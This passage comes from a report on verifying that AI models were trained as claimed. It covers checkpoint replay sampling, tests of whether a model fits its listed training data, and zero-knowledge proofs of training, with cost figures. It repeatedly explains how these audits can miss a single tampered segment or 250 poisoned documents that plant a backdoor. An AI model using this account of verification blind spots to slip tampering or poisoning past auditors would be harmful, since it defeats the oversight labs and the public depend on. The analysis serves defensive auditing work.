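Suppose the example run has 10,000 segments and the checker replays 100. If the provider altered 1% of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Replaying 300 raises it to about 95%. If the provider altered a single segment, replaying 100 gives a 1% chance of finding it, and the checker would have to replay 9,500 to reach 95%.

Each segment lasts about three minutes, so replaying 100 takes five hours on a cluster of the same size. The lab would also have to store a 98 GB checkpoint for every segment, for a total of 980 TB, or 49 times the size of the training data. Longer segments would reduce the storage needed, but replaying 1% of the run would still give a 1% chance of catching a single change.

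Sampling therefore works much better against a provider who skips work to save money than against a saboteur. A provider who skips 1% of the segments saves only 1% of the computing cost, and 100 random checks would probably expose it. A saboteur may need to tamper with just one segment. In the invented run, a segment covers 2 GB of text, over a thousand times the size of the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor.

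### Testing whether the model fits its data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check that relies on the fact that, for a while after training on a text, a model predicts it slightly better than similar text it hasn't been trained on.

The lab gives the checker its checkpoints and an ordered list of its training data. The checker measures the model's error on a listed shard just before and just after the model supposedly read it, and compares the improvement with the improvement on similar text the model hadn't read. If the listed shard shows no extra improvement, the list is probably wrong. An improvement at the wrong checkpoint suggests that the lab misreported the order. The lab also has to commit to its random seed in advance, so that it can't choose a convenient order later.

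The checker only has to run the model, which takes roughly a third of the compute needed to train it on the same text. Small rounding differences don't matter, so the checker can use different hardware from that used in training.

This is a statistical test, so it can't firmly establish the minimum resources needed to cheat. It is also better at finding false entries on the list than at finding data the lab left off. Donaghy and colleagues object that such methods could miss a backdoor, which an attacker can plant with only a few examples. In the invented run, 250 unlisted documents among 4 billion would hardly change the model's error on the listed ones.

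### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof lets somebody show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The trainer first publishes digests of the data, settings and starting weights. Software then expresses each training step as a large set of equations and produces a short proof that the step satisfies them. A checker can verify the proof without seeing the data or repeating the step.

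The trainer must do much more work to produce the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the overhead of its own system with that of earlier ones, including ZKAudit and Kaizen. Akgül and colleagues report much lower overhead for LoRA with their October 2025 design for verifiable fine-tuning.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
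| ZKAudit | Image model with 3.5 million weights | One training step | 328 s | 6 ms |
| Kaizen | Image model with 10.1 million weights | One training step | 882 s | 130 ms |
| Akgül and colleagues | Small LoRA add-on to a language model | One training step | 16.8 s | 7.6 ms |
| Liang and colleagues | Language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | One score of the finished model | 41–59 s | Under 0.5 s |
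| Liang and colleagues | Language model with 13 billion weights | One score of the finished model | 131 s | Under 0.5 s |

If Kaizen's proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving one step of the invented run would take about a week, and proving 100,000 steps would take more than 1,900 years on one machine. The estimate is crude because the models differ in design and many machines could work on different steps at once, but it shows that proving a full pretraining run is far out of reach.

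Akgül and colleagues reduce the work by proving updates only to the LoRA add-on. Doubling the size of the add-on raised the proving time from 16.8 to 31.2 seconds a step, and doubling the length of the text raised it to 40. Making the proofs one after another for one pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would take about 15 hours. The system combines them into a single proof of about 4 MB, which a laptop can check in under 0.2 seconds.

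The method replaces some operations with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised the model's perplexity by 2–3%. The paper acknowledges that proving updates to all the weights is still expensive and doesn't claim that the system is ready for it.

Liang and colleagues needed at least 41 seconds to prove that a model had processed 512 tokens, without any training. Akgül and colleagues report a surprisingly low figure, less than half that time, for proving a full training step on texts of 2,048 tokens. The hardware and methods differ, so both results may be right, but someone should independently repeat the faster one before a lab relies on it.

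The system that Liang and colleagues call a proof of training proves a finished model's score on a test, not how the lab trained it. The lab commits to the model's weights before an auditor chooses the test text, so it can't adjust the model to suit the test. The lab then proves the model's score on that text. The published times are sums of benchmarks for separate operations, so a complete proof could take longer. A backdoored model could easily pass, because the poisoned models described earlier scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

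### A verified run on poisoned data

Replaying or proving every step shows that the trainer followed the recorded recipe, so a run can still pass if the recorded data is poisoned. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude poisoned data from the attacks their audit is meant to catch, as long as the client and provider agreed on that data.

Repeating OPEN-1B's training run would not reveal poisoned data either. The training data comes from public collections containing 332 million documents, and about 80% of the text is from the web. Gensyn relied mainly on the filtering the collections' publishers had already done. If 250 poisoned documents had passed those filters, volunteers could repeat all 80,957 steps and match every digest, even though the model they verified was poisoned.
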